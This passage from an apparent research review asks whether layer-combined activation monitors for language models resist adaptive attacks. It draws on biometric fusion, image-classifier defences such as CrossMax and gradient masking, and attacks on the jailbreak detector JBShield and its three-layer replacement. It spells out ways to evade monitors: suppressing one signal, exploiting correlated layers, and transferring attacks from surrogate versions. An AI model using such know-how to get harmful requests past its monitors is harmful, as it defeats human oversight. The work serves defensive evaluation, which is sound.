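Akhtar's tests show that the benefit depends on which trait the attacker can forge. The face photos shown on a laptop screen matched almost as well as real faces, so a system that checked only faces would have accepted most of them. With a fingerprint check added, the system accepted only 1.2% of these attacks, barely more than the 1% it accepted from ordinary impostors, so an attacker with such a photo would also have to forge a fingerprint.

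An attacker with a latex finger gained little by also forging the face, because the fusion rule gave the face so little weight. Forging only the finger worked 64.9% of the time, and adding the photo raised this to 66.4%.

Wild and colleagues found the opposite pattern with different matchers and the sum rule. The equal error rate was 7.33% with one forged face and 1.19% with one forged finger. They suggest that poor-quality face images contributed to this result. Designers therefore cannot assume that the same trait is the weak point in every system.

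If a system uses the median score of five traits, an attacker has to forge three to control the result. Requiring a majority makes the system harder to fool only if each forgery takes separate work. Three fake fingers need three moulds, but an attacker who could alter several scores with one change would avoid that extra work.

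## How far network layers resemble separate biometric traits

An attacker may be able to lower every layer's score in a multi-layer monitor with a single change to the input, because all the layers process it. Results from biometrics apply to monitors only to the extent that lowering all the scores this way is hard.

### Translating between the two settings

Similar rules for combining scores can have opposite effects on security in the two settings, because a forger wants high match scores and an evader wants low detection scores. A biometric system that accepts a person only if every trait matches corresponds to a monitor that flags an input if any layer flags it, since in both cases the attacker must beat every detector.

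| Biometric system | Activation monitor |
|---|---|
| Genuine user | Harmless input |
| Impostor using their own traits | Plainly worded harmful request |
| Impostor with a forged trait | Harmful request reworded to evade the monitor |
| Accept only if every trait matches | Flag if any layer flags (maximum rule) |
| Accept if any trait matches | Flag only if every layer flags (conjunction) |
| Sum of log likelihood ratios | Weighted mean of logits |
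| False acceptance | Missed attack |
| Rejection of a genuine user | False positive |

### One input produces every score

A silicone finger does not change the impostor's face, so researchers could simulate a forgery by replacing only one of the two scores. Rewording a request, however, changes the vectors that enter the network, so it can change the activations at every layer.

Correlation between layers can help either the attacker or the defender. A rewording that makes a request look harmless at all 32 layers may take no more work than one that fools a single layer. But a rewording that lowers the score at layer 10 might also raise it at layer 20, and the attacker cannot get the first effect without the second. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* advises designers to account for such limits, because an attacker cannot change correlated features independently. When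 Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield, the detector that requires two scores to pass their thresholds, wording changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other.

A multi-layer monitor is more like a biometric system that runs several matching programs on the same sample than one that checks several traits, such as a face and a finger. In *An Introduction to Multibiometrics*, Ross (2007) calls these multi-algorithm and multimodal systems, respectively. Ross argues that forging several traits is difficult, if not impossible. The advantages Ross gives for multi-algorithm systems are instead better accuracy and lower sensor costs.

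A monitor with a probe at each layer is a multi-algorithm system in this sense. Hollinsworth and colleagues fit their six linear probes independently, but all six read activations that the same network computed from the same transcript.

Biometric matchers that score the same sample tend to produce correlated scores. Poh and Bengio (2005), in *How Do Correlation and Variance of Base-Experts Affect Fusion in Biometric Authentication*, combined three face matchers and two voice matchers in pairs, using recordings of 52 people. Scores from two matchers for the same trait were highly correlated, while scores from a face matcher and a voice matcher had a correlation near zero.

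### The harmful behaviour has to survive

An impostor with a fake fingerprint only has to get past the sensor. An attacker who rewords a request has to get past the monitor and still get real help from the model, which rules out many changes that would lower the monitor's scores.

Derya and Sunar found that whether an attack on JBShield produced harmful answers depended on which of the detector's two scores it targeted. They used an automated search to add a string of tokens to each of 100 harmful requests, aiming only to lower one score. When they targeted the score for jailbreak-like activations, the search quickly succeeded on all 100 requests, but none of them produced a harmful answer. When they targeted the score for harmful content, the search produced strings for 94 requests. All 94 evaded the detector, but only half produced a harmful answer.

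How much this requirement limits the attacker depends on whether the probe reads something that the model needs in order to misbehave. *HARC* (2026) compares the harmfulness and refusal directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They are most alike around layer 12 and diverge most in layers 20 to 28. An attacker has to suppress refusal to get an answer. Where the directions nearly coincide, doing so should also lower a harmfulness probe's score. In the late layers, an attacker could suppress refusal and leave the sign of harm intact. *HARC* offers this as a hypothesis about why certain jailbreaks work. If it is right, a late layer could catch some jailbreaks that a middle layer misses, at least until attackers target the late layer too.

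### How many independent detectors the layers are worth

Poh and Bengio give a formula for how much an average of several scores varies. If L scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, it simplifies to

variance of the mean = σ² × (1 + (L − 1)ρ) / L

The mean of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of detectors:

L_eff = L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

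With 32 layers and a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the effective number of independent layers is about 1.24, so averaging all 32 reduces noise only slightly compared with using one. Adding more layers would not help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between layers | Effective number, 6 layers | Effective number, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
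| 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The correlation between probes has to be measured on harmless cases alone or harmful cases alone. In a mixture of the two, any two working probes will be correlated because both give harmful cases higher scores.

In real networks, some layers are more correlated with each other than others. Suppose 32 layers form four groups of eight neighbours, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between groups. Using all 32 layers is then equivalent to using about 2.2 independent detectors, while using one layer from each group is equivalent to about 2.1. A few widely spaced layers can therefore work nearly as well as all of them.

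Layers also differ in how useful they are for detection. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tested whether trends in a model's internal uncertainty could reveal jailbreaks, using models with 28, 32 and 36 layers. The signal was strongest between about 50% and 85% of the way through the network and much weaker at the final layer.

Adding a weak layer can make an average worse. Poh and Bengio consider two detectors whose scores have the same average gap between genuine users and impostors but different amounts of noise. If the scores are uncorrelated, adding the noisier detector helps only if its variance is less than three times that of the better one. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit under their formula falls to about 1.2 times.

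The effective number describes how well averaging removes noise, not how hard the monitor is to evade. Under the maximum rule, evasion depends on how often all the layers miss the same attack. If attacks evade each of three layers 20% of the time, they evade all three 0.8% of the time when the layers fail independently and 20% of the time when the layers are fully dependent.

Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose each layer misses 20% of reworded attacks. Half of those misses are attacks that fool every layer, and the other half occur independently in each layer. About 10.1% of attacks then get past all three layers. Adding another 29 layers would lower this only to the 10% that fool every layer.

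### How large a change the attacker needs

White-box attackers can use gradients to find a change that lowers many scores at once. For a small change δ to the vectors that enter the network, the logit at layer ℓ changes by approximately

g_ℓ·δ

where g_ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the input raises that logit fastest. Suppose every gradient has length g and the attacker needs to lower every logit by m. With one layer, the smallest change that works has length m/g and points directly against the gradient.

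If the gradients of L layers are all at right angles, the attacker needs a step of m/g against each one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the combined change has length

(m/g) × √L

For 32 layers, that is about 5.7 times as large as the change for one layer. If all the gradients point the same way, one step of m/g lowers every logit and the extra layers add nothing. In between, if every pair of gradients has cosine similarity c, the length is

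(m/g) × √(L / (1 + (L − 1)c))

This is the square root of the effective number, with the gradients' similarity, c, replacing the correlation between scores. When c is 0.8, fooling all 32 layers takes a change only 11% larger than fooling one.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived the same relationship for image networks that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling objects and estimating distances. Vulnerability to a small change falls as 1/√M for M unrelated tasks, and more slowly if the tasks' gradients are correlated. They also tested a network that labels every pixel in a street scene, treating each pixel as a task. The average gradient shrank as they included more pixels.

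Mao and colleagues also claim that no attack could fool infinitely many uncorrelated tasks, but this is a stronger claim than their formula supports. The formula covers only very small changes and assumes that the gradients are random and average to zero. Probes at different layers all learn to detect the same property, so they are less likely to meet that assumption than probes for unrelated tasks.

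The 5.7 figure also overstates what a monitor gains under the maximum rule, because that rule requires a higher threshold at each layer. Suppose a harmful request scores 6 standard deviations above the harmless average at every layer. With the earlier thresholds for a 1% false positive rate (2.33 for one layer, 3.42 for each of 32 independent layers), the attacker has to lower the logit by 3.67 if the monitor uses one layer, and all 32 logits by 2.58 each if it uses 32. The change needed for 32 layers is therefore about 4 times as large as for one. If the request scores only 4 standard deviations above average, the change needed is about twice as large.

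The choice between averaging logits and taking their maximum can matter more when layers respond to the input with different strengths. Suppose three layers have gradients at right angles, and a small input change can affect the first layer's logit ten times as strongly as either of the others. If lowering one of the other two logits by m takes a change of 1 unit, lowering all three by m takes 1.42 units, but lowering their mean by m takes only 0.30. A mean that includes one highly sensitive layer can therefore be easier to evade than a less sensitive layer alone. If all three layers responded equally strongly, the mean and the maximum would need the same change.

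*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) applies similar geometry to a detector that counts votes from its layers. It calculates how far each layer's activation is from the point where that layer's vote would change. An attacker who must change Γ votes has to shift the activations by at least the Γ-th smallest of these distances. This is only a lower limit on the shift needed to cause a wrong decision, although the paper calls it the exact distance. For example, if four layers are each at distance 1 and their boundaries are at right angles, the limit is 1, but changing all four votes takes a shift of 2. The guarantee also applies to changes in activations rather than text, and replacing one word can move an activation a long way.

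### Limits of the linear picture

Probes with unrelated weight vectors can still have similar gradients with respect to the input. If a network copies a feature from one direction at layer 10 to a perpendicular direction at layer 20, any input change that alters the feature moves the logits of the probes at both layers. The rotation of the deception direction with depth is therefore not evidence that an attacker needs a separate change to evade each probe.

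Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, and they can point in quite different directions once the input has changed. Text attacks rarely make small changes. A user cannot change a token slightly, only replace it with another, and can also rewrite the whole request as a story. The only limit on the size of the change is that the new request must still get a harmful answer.

The length of the smallest change is also a poor measure of the work needed to find it. An attack that requires a large change may be easier to find than one that requires a tiny change if many more rewordings work. The √L result explains how separate layers could make a monitor stronger, but it does not predict how many attempts or hours an attacker would need.

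### Correlation on ordinary data and under attack

Developers can easily measure how closely detectors on different layers agree on ordinary inputs, but the result may not apply to attacks. Suppose two detectors respond to different features of normal text, so their scores are uncorrelated, but certain strings of odd symbols lower both scores. These strings are so rare in normal text that they barely affect the correlation, yet an attacker could use one to evade both detectors.

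Layers whose scores are strongly correlated may still have different weaknesses. For example, two layers' scores might have a correlation of 0.8 because both depend on the topic. An attacker who needs an answer on that topic can't change it, and may have to exploit a different weakness at each layer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether attackers can get the same harmful requests past two safeguards when they reword the requests separately for each. The second is whether the two safeguards miss the same wordings. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards at once. Answering one does not answer the others, and only the third directly measures how hard a combined monitor is to evade.

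In tests on Vicuna-7B, agreement between layers changed with the type of prompt. On plainly worded harmful requests, a probe at the middle layer blocked 89% and a probe at an earlier layer blocked 21%. An automated search then added fluent sentences before each request, chosen to make the model answer. Neither probe blocked any of the resulting 100 prompts, although the middle probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on plain text. On Llama-2, which is harder to jailbreak, the middle probe still blocked 49% of such prompts and the earlier probe blocked none.

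A correlation measured on attacks can also make safeguards appear to share a weakness when some requests are just easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same search against Vicuna with no safeguards, and success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between runs. Pairs of safeguards, excluding the separate text classifier, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Accounting for how easily the unguarded model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation.

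### Attacks aimed at one layer

A more direct test is to design an attack against one layer and see how it affects the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) did this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* with ResNet152, an image network they had trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. They trained linear probes at many depths to predict the class. They then altered 512 pictures to fool the probe at one layer, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tested all the other probes on them.

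The attack reduced accuracy to zero at its target layer but left distant layers mostly unaffected. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and an attack on one group did not generally transfer to the other two. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the network's final output instead, accuracy fell sharply only at the last few layers. Even when the network classified an attacked picture of a dog as a car, the probes at earlier layers still classified it as a dog.

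These results show that the gradients at different depths of that network do not all point the same way. They also suggest that detectors on dozens of layers may protect only about as well as three detectors. If the layers within each group fail together and the groups are independent, the linear picture implies that fooling every detector takes a change about √3, or 1.7, times as large as fooling one. This estimate is rough, partly because the √L formula measures the overall length of the change, while this experiment limited the change to each pixel separately.

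Each attack in the experiment had only one target and was not optimized to fool other layers too. The test therefore measures how well static attacks transfer, and an attacker who targets all the layers together could do much better. Transfer may also be easier between a monitor's probes, because a probe for harmful content can make only one mistake that helps the attacker, whereas a picture can be mistaken for any of nine wrong classes and different layers may be closest to making different mistakes.

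Attacks can, however, transfer between separate networks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested attacks that apply the same change to many images. Changes designed for the raw images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on other models, but changes designed for the activations at any inner layer failed, even on models with the same architecture. Two networks can therefore share a weakness just because they receive the same input and perform the same task. The layers of a single network share even more, yet Fort and Lakshminarayanan found little transfer between distant layers, so shared inputs alone do not determine how well an attack transfers.

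For language models, Derya and Sunar provide a partial test on Llama-3-8B. Their attack tried to remove the signs of refusal at layer 18, and they measured how closely the activations matched the refusal direction at several layers. At layer 18, the attack prompts scored close to zero, between ordinary harmless prompts and openly harmful ones. By layer 32, later processing had moved them back towards the harmful group, but on average they remained between the two, so the attack partly carried over to later layers.

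A monitor that reads several layers could detect this, but the attack was not designed to control layer 32. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made a full table of transfer between layers for images, but nobody appears to have published one for a language model. It remains unknown how many independent detectors a language model's layers are worth under attack.

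## Adaptive attacks on image classifiers that combine layers

Researchers have been attacking image classifiers that read many layers for longer than they have been attacking similar monitors on language models. Most of these defences did well in their designers' tests but much worse against attacks that outsiders built specifically to beat them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. For instance, a network may classify a photo of a dog as a car after a change that people can barely see. Researchers limit how much the attacker may change each pixel value, commonly to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written as 8/255. A defence's accuracy under attack is the share of images it still classifies correctly when the attacker stays within the limit.

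The standard search, projected gradient descent, calculates how each pixel affects the network's error and nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error. It then trims any change that exceeds the limit and repeats the process, sometimes hundreds of times. Many papers use AutoAttack, a suite of four automated attacks. The test images usually come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of tiny photos sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

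Some defences are designed to classify altered images correctly, while others are designed only to detect them. A detector is closer to an activation monitor, although it checks for signs of tampering rather than harmful content. To beat it, an attacker has to make the network misclassify the image without the detector flagging it.

### Three detectors that read many layers

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, built a detector from the distances between an image's activation and those of normal images. At each layer, they find the k nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 normal images and calculate

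LID = −1 / [(1/k) × Σ log(r_i / r_k)]

Here r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and r_k is the distance to the furthest of the k neighbours. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.4, while three at 3.2, 3.6 and 4 give about 9.1. When the data around a point vary in more directions, more of its neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. Normal images vary in relatively few directions, and Ma and colleagues expected an attack to move an image in other directions, which would raise its LID.

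Their CIFAR-10 network produces 26 of these scores, one per processing stage, and logistic regression combines them in a weighted sum. The detector had an AUROC of 0.989 against the strongest attack they tried. Even when they trained it only on the simplest attack, its AUROC against the strongest was 0.933.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) replaces LID with the Mahalanobis distance. At every layer, the detector measures how far an image's activation is from the nearest class of training images, and logistic regression again combines these distances in a weighted sum. Unlike a single Mahalanobis distance over the scores of all the layers, a weighted sum does not detect an unusual combination of distances if each is normal by itself.

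Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) combines layers by voting. At every layer, it finds the training images closest to a new image and counts their labels. If most of the neighbours are dogs at every layer, the image is classified as a dog with high credibility. If the neighbours are dogs in the early layers but cars in the late layers, credibility is low, and the operator can reject the image.

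Reading more layers often helped detectors catch fixed attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) trained and tested detectors on the simplest attack. On CIFAR-100, moving from the next-to-last layer to all layers raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector from 0.84 to 0.999 and that of the LID detector from 0.81 to 0.92. But they also report that detectors reading all layers generalized less well to attacks missing from their training data. The nearest-neighbour method, which they had converted into a detector, did very poorly with all layers.

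### How attackers beat the early detectors

Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that searched for changes that would both fool the network and lower the LID score at one late layer. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed on 95.7% of 1,000 images when the detector read only that layer, and on all of them when it read every layer. Both tests lowered the score at the same single layer, so the small difference doesn't show how well the all-layer detector would resist an attack on every layer it reads.

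In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain why such a high failure rate was suspicious. The attack had no limit on how much it could change the image, so it could have turned the image into anything, and a search that still failed must have been getting stuck. The gradient took account only of the image's current nearest neighbours, so it did not point towards positions where different neighbours would give a lower LID.

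They then beat the detector without using it in the attack. They made adversarial examples that the network misclassified by a wide margin, changing each pixel value by at most about 4/255. The network's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector flagged only 3% of the altered images, compared with 2% of unaltered ones. Reading every layer had therefore not protected the network even against a new kind of static attack. Ma and colleagues had meant the detector as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

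Deep k-nearest neighbours failed against an attack that targeted all its layers together. Papernot and McDaniel had tested it by making an image's first-layer activation resemble that of an image from another class, hoping that the later layers' activations would become similar too. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) attacked the neighbour counts instead. A training image either is or isn't among the nearest neighbours, so a gradient search can't optimise the counts directly. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this hard cut-off with a smooth curve and summed the results over all the layers.

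On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier was 98.8% accurate on unaltered images. With changes of up to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 88.9% under the original attack and 17.4% under the new one. At 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. The attacker did not have to fool every layer. In one example from Sitawarin and Wagner, most neighbours at the first layer still belonged to the correct class, but neighbours at the later layers outvoted them.

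Rejecting every image with a credibility score below 0.1 would have stopped 72% of the successful attacks at 0.2 and 57% at 0.3. But it would have cut accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.2%. Sitawarin and Wagner also did not try to raise the credibility of their altered images.

The Mahalanobis detector lasted longer as a standard point of comparison. Its designers tested it with meaningless images optimized to lie close to a class, either at the next-to-last layer or at many layers together. Disguising an altered photo is a different task. Cohen and colleagues later tested the detector against a defence-aware attack, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 90.7% to 92.3%. However, they had designed that attack to beat a different detector, so the result doesn't show how well the Mahalanobis detector withstands an attack designed against it.

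*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an attack that targets the Mahalanobis distance. The attack cut detection from 100% to 0% while fooling the network just as often, without larger changes to the images. It also evaded a second detector fitted on different data, so the attacker needed to know only what kind of detector was in use. The paper studies an unusual type of adversarial image with large changes, so the figures may not hold for small changes. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on medical scans, uses a three-layer Mahalanobis detector as a baseline and notes that it handles typical attacks well but is vulnerable to adaptive ones.

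At least one defence, *Deep Latent Defence* (2019), appears to be an exception. It combines nearest-neighbour checks on the outputs of several encoders. Its designers attacked all the encoders together, pulling each altered image towards the centre of the wrong class, and the defence still caught a high proportion of the altered images. This was a more serious test than the one Ma and colleagues ran. But the LID and nearest-neighbour defences also withstood attacks by their own designers, so this result is only weak evidence that the defence is hard to evade.

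### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and CrossMax

The most direct test of combining layers began in 2024 with a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. They had found that an attack on one group of layers in their network mostly left the others unaffected, so they combined the predictions of the probes at every layer so that an attacker would have to fool many layers at once.

They rejected the mean of logits because one layer can outweigh the rest. Their alternative, CrossMax, works in three steps:

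1. At each layer, subtract the highest logit from all the logits, so that the layer's favourite class scores 0 and every other class scores below 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest score at any layer, so that every class scores 0 at its best layer.
3. For each class, take the median score across layers, or the k-th highest, and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose a photo shows a dog and an attacker has pushed up the car logit at one of three layers.

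| Layer | Dog logit | Car logit | Dog after steps 1 and 2 | Car after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| C (attacked) | 2 | 50 | −48 | 0 |
| Combined | Mean: 3 | Mean: 17 | Median: 0 | Median: −3 |

The mean of the logits gives "car" and CrossMax gives "dog". Raising the car logit at layer C from 50 to 5,000 would not change the CrossMax result.

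When combining layers, the released code uses each class's third-highest score across layers instead of the median. A class that at least three layers rank first therefore gets 0, the best possible score. To do better than a tie, the attacker must leave at most two layers ranking the correct class first, so this rule is nearly as demanding for the attacker as the maximum rule for monitors.

The full defence had two more ingredients. The network received each image as a stack of four copies at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. The strongest version also combined three separately trained networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported the following accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

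| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 41% | 25% |
| Several resolutions, layers combined | 53% | 46% |
| Several resolutions, three saved copies of the network combined | 68% | 48% |
| Several resolutions, layers combined, three networks combined | 72% | 48% |

The best models on the public leaderboard scored 74% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100, but their developers had trained them on attacked images, which takes much more computation. Combining layers seemed to add 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. Combining copies of the network that were saved near the end of a single training run did at least as well, so even these gains are not evidence that layers are an especially good source of independent votes.

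### How the fusion rule hid successful attacks

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) showed that much of this apparent strength came from gradient masking. Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients do not lead the attacker's search towards successful attacks that exist nearby.

Athalye and colleagues had already found this problem to be common. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partly. They list several warning signs: attacks that take one large step do better than attacks that take many small ones, attackers who cannot see inside the network do better than those who can, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, allowing larger changes does not help the attacker, and attacks with no limit on the size of the change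 sometimes fail.

CrossMax makes the search difficult because the result depends on whichever layer currently has the third-highest score for a class. The gradient shows how to change that layer's score, but after a small change a different layer may have the third-highest score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect and describe it as a game of cat and mouse. The random changes to the image make the search harder still, since a direction that works for one set of random changes may not work for the next.

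Zhang and colleagues ran two checks on the original evaluation. First, they plotted the network's error for small changes to an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they held the random choices fixed. Second, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have a successful attack nearby. The original attack code found one only 60% of the time.

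Their own attack first targeted a version of the defence that replaced CrossMax with a simple mean of the layers' logits. They then tried the resulting adversarial examples on the real defence, and many of them worked. If CrossMax had eliminated adversarial examples rather than made them harder to find, these images should have failed.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also tried replacing the ranking step with a mean. Accuracy under attack fell from 58% to 39% in one CIFAR-100 model but did not collapse completely, which they took as a sign that CrossMax was not masking gradients. But they only tested each version against attacks on itself, not whether attacks on the averaging version would also fool the original.

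Their second argument for the defence was that attacks on it produced recognizable pictures. When they started from a blank grey image and altered it until the network classified it as an apple, the result looked like an apple, whereas an ordinary network would have classified something that looked like noise as an apple. Robust networks often behave this way, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a network that behaves this way need not be robust. This network's gradients were easy to interpret even though it was easy to fool.

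Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws to deal with the randomness. They then refined the transferred images against the real defence and repeated this stage several times. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images from each collection as they added each step.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 64% |
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54% | 35% |
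| Search on the averaging version, then transfer | 33% | 22% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 28% | 20% |
| Complete attack, after correction | 11% | 14% |

### The evaluators' own mistake

The first version of the paper gave much lower final figures, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. Fort could not reproduce them and found the reason in December 2024, as described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round was supposed to stay within 8/255 of the original image, but it measured that limit from the image the previous round had altered.

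The total change could therefore grow by 8/255 every round. Fort measured about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255, nearly two-thirds of the full range. A change that large can cover up the original picture, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the classifier is easy to fool. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, quickly acknowledged the mistake.

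The corrected attack still fools the network on about 88% of the CIFAR-10 images that it would otherwise classify correctly, and about 78% of those in CIFAR-100. Fort found that the first round stayed within the limit, so the error probably did not affect the earlier steps in the table. Those steps already show that AutoAttack had missed many successful attacks. The error also shows that adaptive attacks need as much checking as defences do, because a faulty attack can make a defence look too weak as easily as too strong.

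### How much robustness was left

Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness, and the corrected figures partly support this. An ordinary network scores almost zero at 8/255, so 11% and 14% are improvements, though far below the 74% and 43% of the best leaderboard models. Fort also attacked a stronger version that combined all 54 layers and found a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues used models trained with the public code because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their strongest ones, so nobody has retested the version that scored 72%. But accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack could lower it.

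Some of the remaining attacks may not be failures of the classifier. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the network's wrong answers. They saw a road in an image that had originally shown a house, and a mountain in one that had originally shown the sea. An attack that changes what people see has changed the image's content. Similarly, a request reworded so that it no longer asks for anything harmful has not evaded a monitor. Two images are too few to show how often attacks on the classifier change what people see.

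It is also unclear how much of the remaining robustness comes from combining layers. Zhang and colleagues did not run the corrected attack on a version that read only the last layer, so the different resolutions and the noise could account for all of it. Their result shows that the complete defence was much weaker than it had seemed, but not that combining layers is useless.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested layer fusion by itself, using ordinary networks without the multiple resolutions. Averaging the layers' logits lost its accuracy at about the same attack strength as the last layer alone, around 3/255, while CrossMax kept some accuracy at 5/255. The result for averaging suggests that dozens of extra layers added almost nothing against an attacker who targeted them all, which is a bad sign for monitors that average logits. CrossMax's advantage is harder to interpret because the attacks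 were optimized through CrossMax itself, which later turned out to mask gradients.

### From pixels to text

Tokens can't be changed in tiny steps the way pixels can, so a language model's monitor may be harder to evade by automated search than these image defences were. But the image attackers could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and someone rewording a request has no such limit.

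Gradient masking does not stop people who reword requests by hand, because they don't use gradients. It can stop an automated attacker who searches directly against the monitor, but that attacker may be able to search against a simpler version first, as Zhang and colleagues did. A developer who combines probes by their maximum or median should therefore also attack the mean of the same probes' logits and check whether the successful attacks evade the real monitor too.

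## Adaptive attacks on language-model monitors that combine layers

Researchers have run far fewer tests of this kind on language models. Derya and Sunar ran the most complete one. They defeated the jailbreak detector JBShield, built a replacement that reads three layers, and then attacked the replacement. Their best attacks succeeded on about half of the requests they tried against JBShield and on 7 of 100 against the replacement. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the extra layers may explain only a small part of it.

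### Silencing one of JBShield's two signals

JBShield compares the activation at the last token of a prompt with two directions. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from plainly worded versions of the same harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores high on both. A plainly worded harmful request should score high only on the first, so the developer relies on the model to refuse it. The layer for each direction is chosen separately, so JBShield may already use activations from two different layers.

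JBShield's designers reported that a standard type of automated attack never succeeded against it on the model Llama-3-8B, even after they adapted the attack to the detector. Derya and Sunar later attacked it on the same model, using 100 harmful requests and full knowledge of how JBShield works. When they tried only to stop the model from refusing, JBShield caught nearly every attempt, and 1% to 6% succeeded. When they also suppressed the signal for harmful content, the search produced usable attacks for 88 of the 100 requests. Of those 88, 47 (53.4%) evaded the detector and got a harmful answer.

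That was the best of five versions of the attack, and the five averaged 46.2%. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples gave success rates between 43.6% and 64.1% of usable attacks, so the weakness did not depend on one particular calibration. JBShield also has a mode that adjusts the model's activations to steer it towards refusing, and 30.7% of usable attacks still succeeded in that mode.

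The attacks succeeded because JBShield flags a prompt only when both of its signals fire. In the main test, the signal for harmful content fired on none of the 88 attacks, but the jailbreak signal fired on all of them. If JBShield had flagged prompts when either signal fired, it would have caught all 88 without reading any more layers, although it would also have raised more false alarms. An attacker would then have adapted to the new rule. The experiment does not show how well that would have worked, because the search stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged a prompt, which required suppressing only one signal.

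### Attacking the replacement

The replacement is Representation Trajectory Verification, the Mahalanobis detector that uses 15 scores from three layers and five token positions. Suppressing one score is not enough to evade it.

Derya and Sunar first tested the new monitor against static attacks, using 164 prompts from their attacks on JBShield. The monitor caught all 164 at a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, and 133 (81%) at one meant to give 1%.

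They then designed two attacks against the new monitor, again with full knowledge of how it works, including its threshold. One succeeded on 4 of 100 requests and the other on 7. The 95% confidence interval for 7 in 100 runs from about 3% to 14%, so that attack's true success rate could be twice as high but is very unlikely to be close to JBShield's.

The stronger attack on the new monitor took 13 times as many search steps per request as the attack on JBShield. That ratio is probably too high, because the average for JBShield seems to leave out the 12 requests on which the search failed, while the average for the new monitor includes failures. If the 12 failed searches ran to their limit, counting them would bring the ratio down to about 5. However, the number of search steps per success matters more to an attacker, and under the same assumption it was about 30 times as high for the new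 monitor as for JBShield.

The low success rate also depends on a threshold low enough that the new monitor flagged 7 of 100 harmless test prompts. A threshold that flagged fewer harmless prompts would let more attacks through, and Derya and Sunar do not report how their adaptive attacks would do against one.

### Does looking harmless conflict with getting a harmful answer?

Derya and Sunar believe the new monitor is hard to evade because the attacker has two conflicting aims. To get a harmful answer, the attacker must suppress the model's tendency to refuse, which changes the activations along the refusal direction. To evade the monitor, the attacker must make the activations match those of harmless prompts at all three depths. Later layers also transform the activations in ways the attacker can influence only indirectly, so hiding the signs of harm at layer 18 does not hide them at layer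 32. On this view, the 7 successful attacks used requests that already resembled harmless ones.

Some of the results fit this account. The attacks got the model to comply on 95% of the requests, so the hard part was evading the monitor. The stronger attack's successful searches took about a third as many steps as its average search, which suggests that running the attack for longer would have added few successes.

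Other results do not fit the claim that the two aims conflict directly at layer 18. At that layer, the monitor scores harmless prompts above zero and openly harmful ones below zero. The attacks on JBShield moved prompts from the harmful side to around zero, closer to the harmless side. This is expected, because the model does not refuse harmless prompts. A direct conflict should also have produced some prompts that evaded the monitor but that the model refused. Across 200 attempts, the model complied with every prompt that evaded the monitor.

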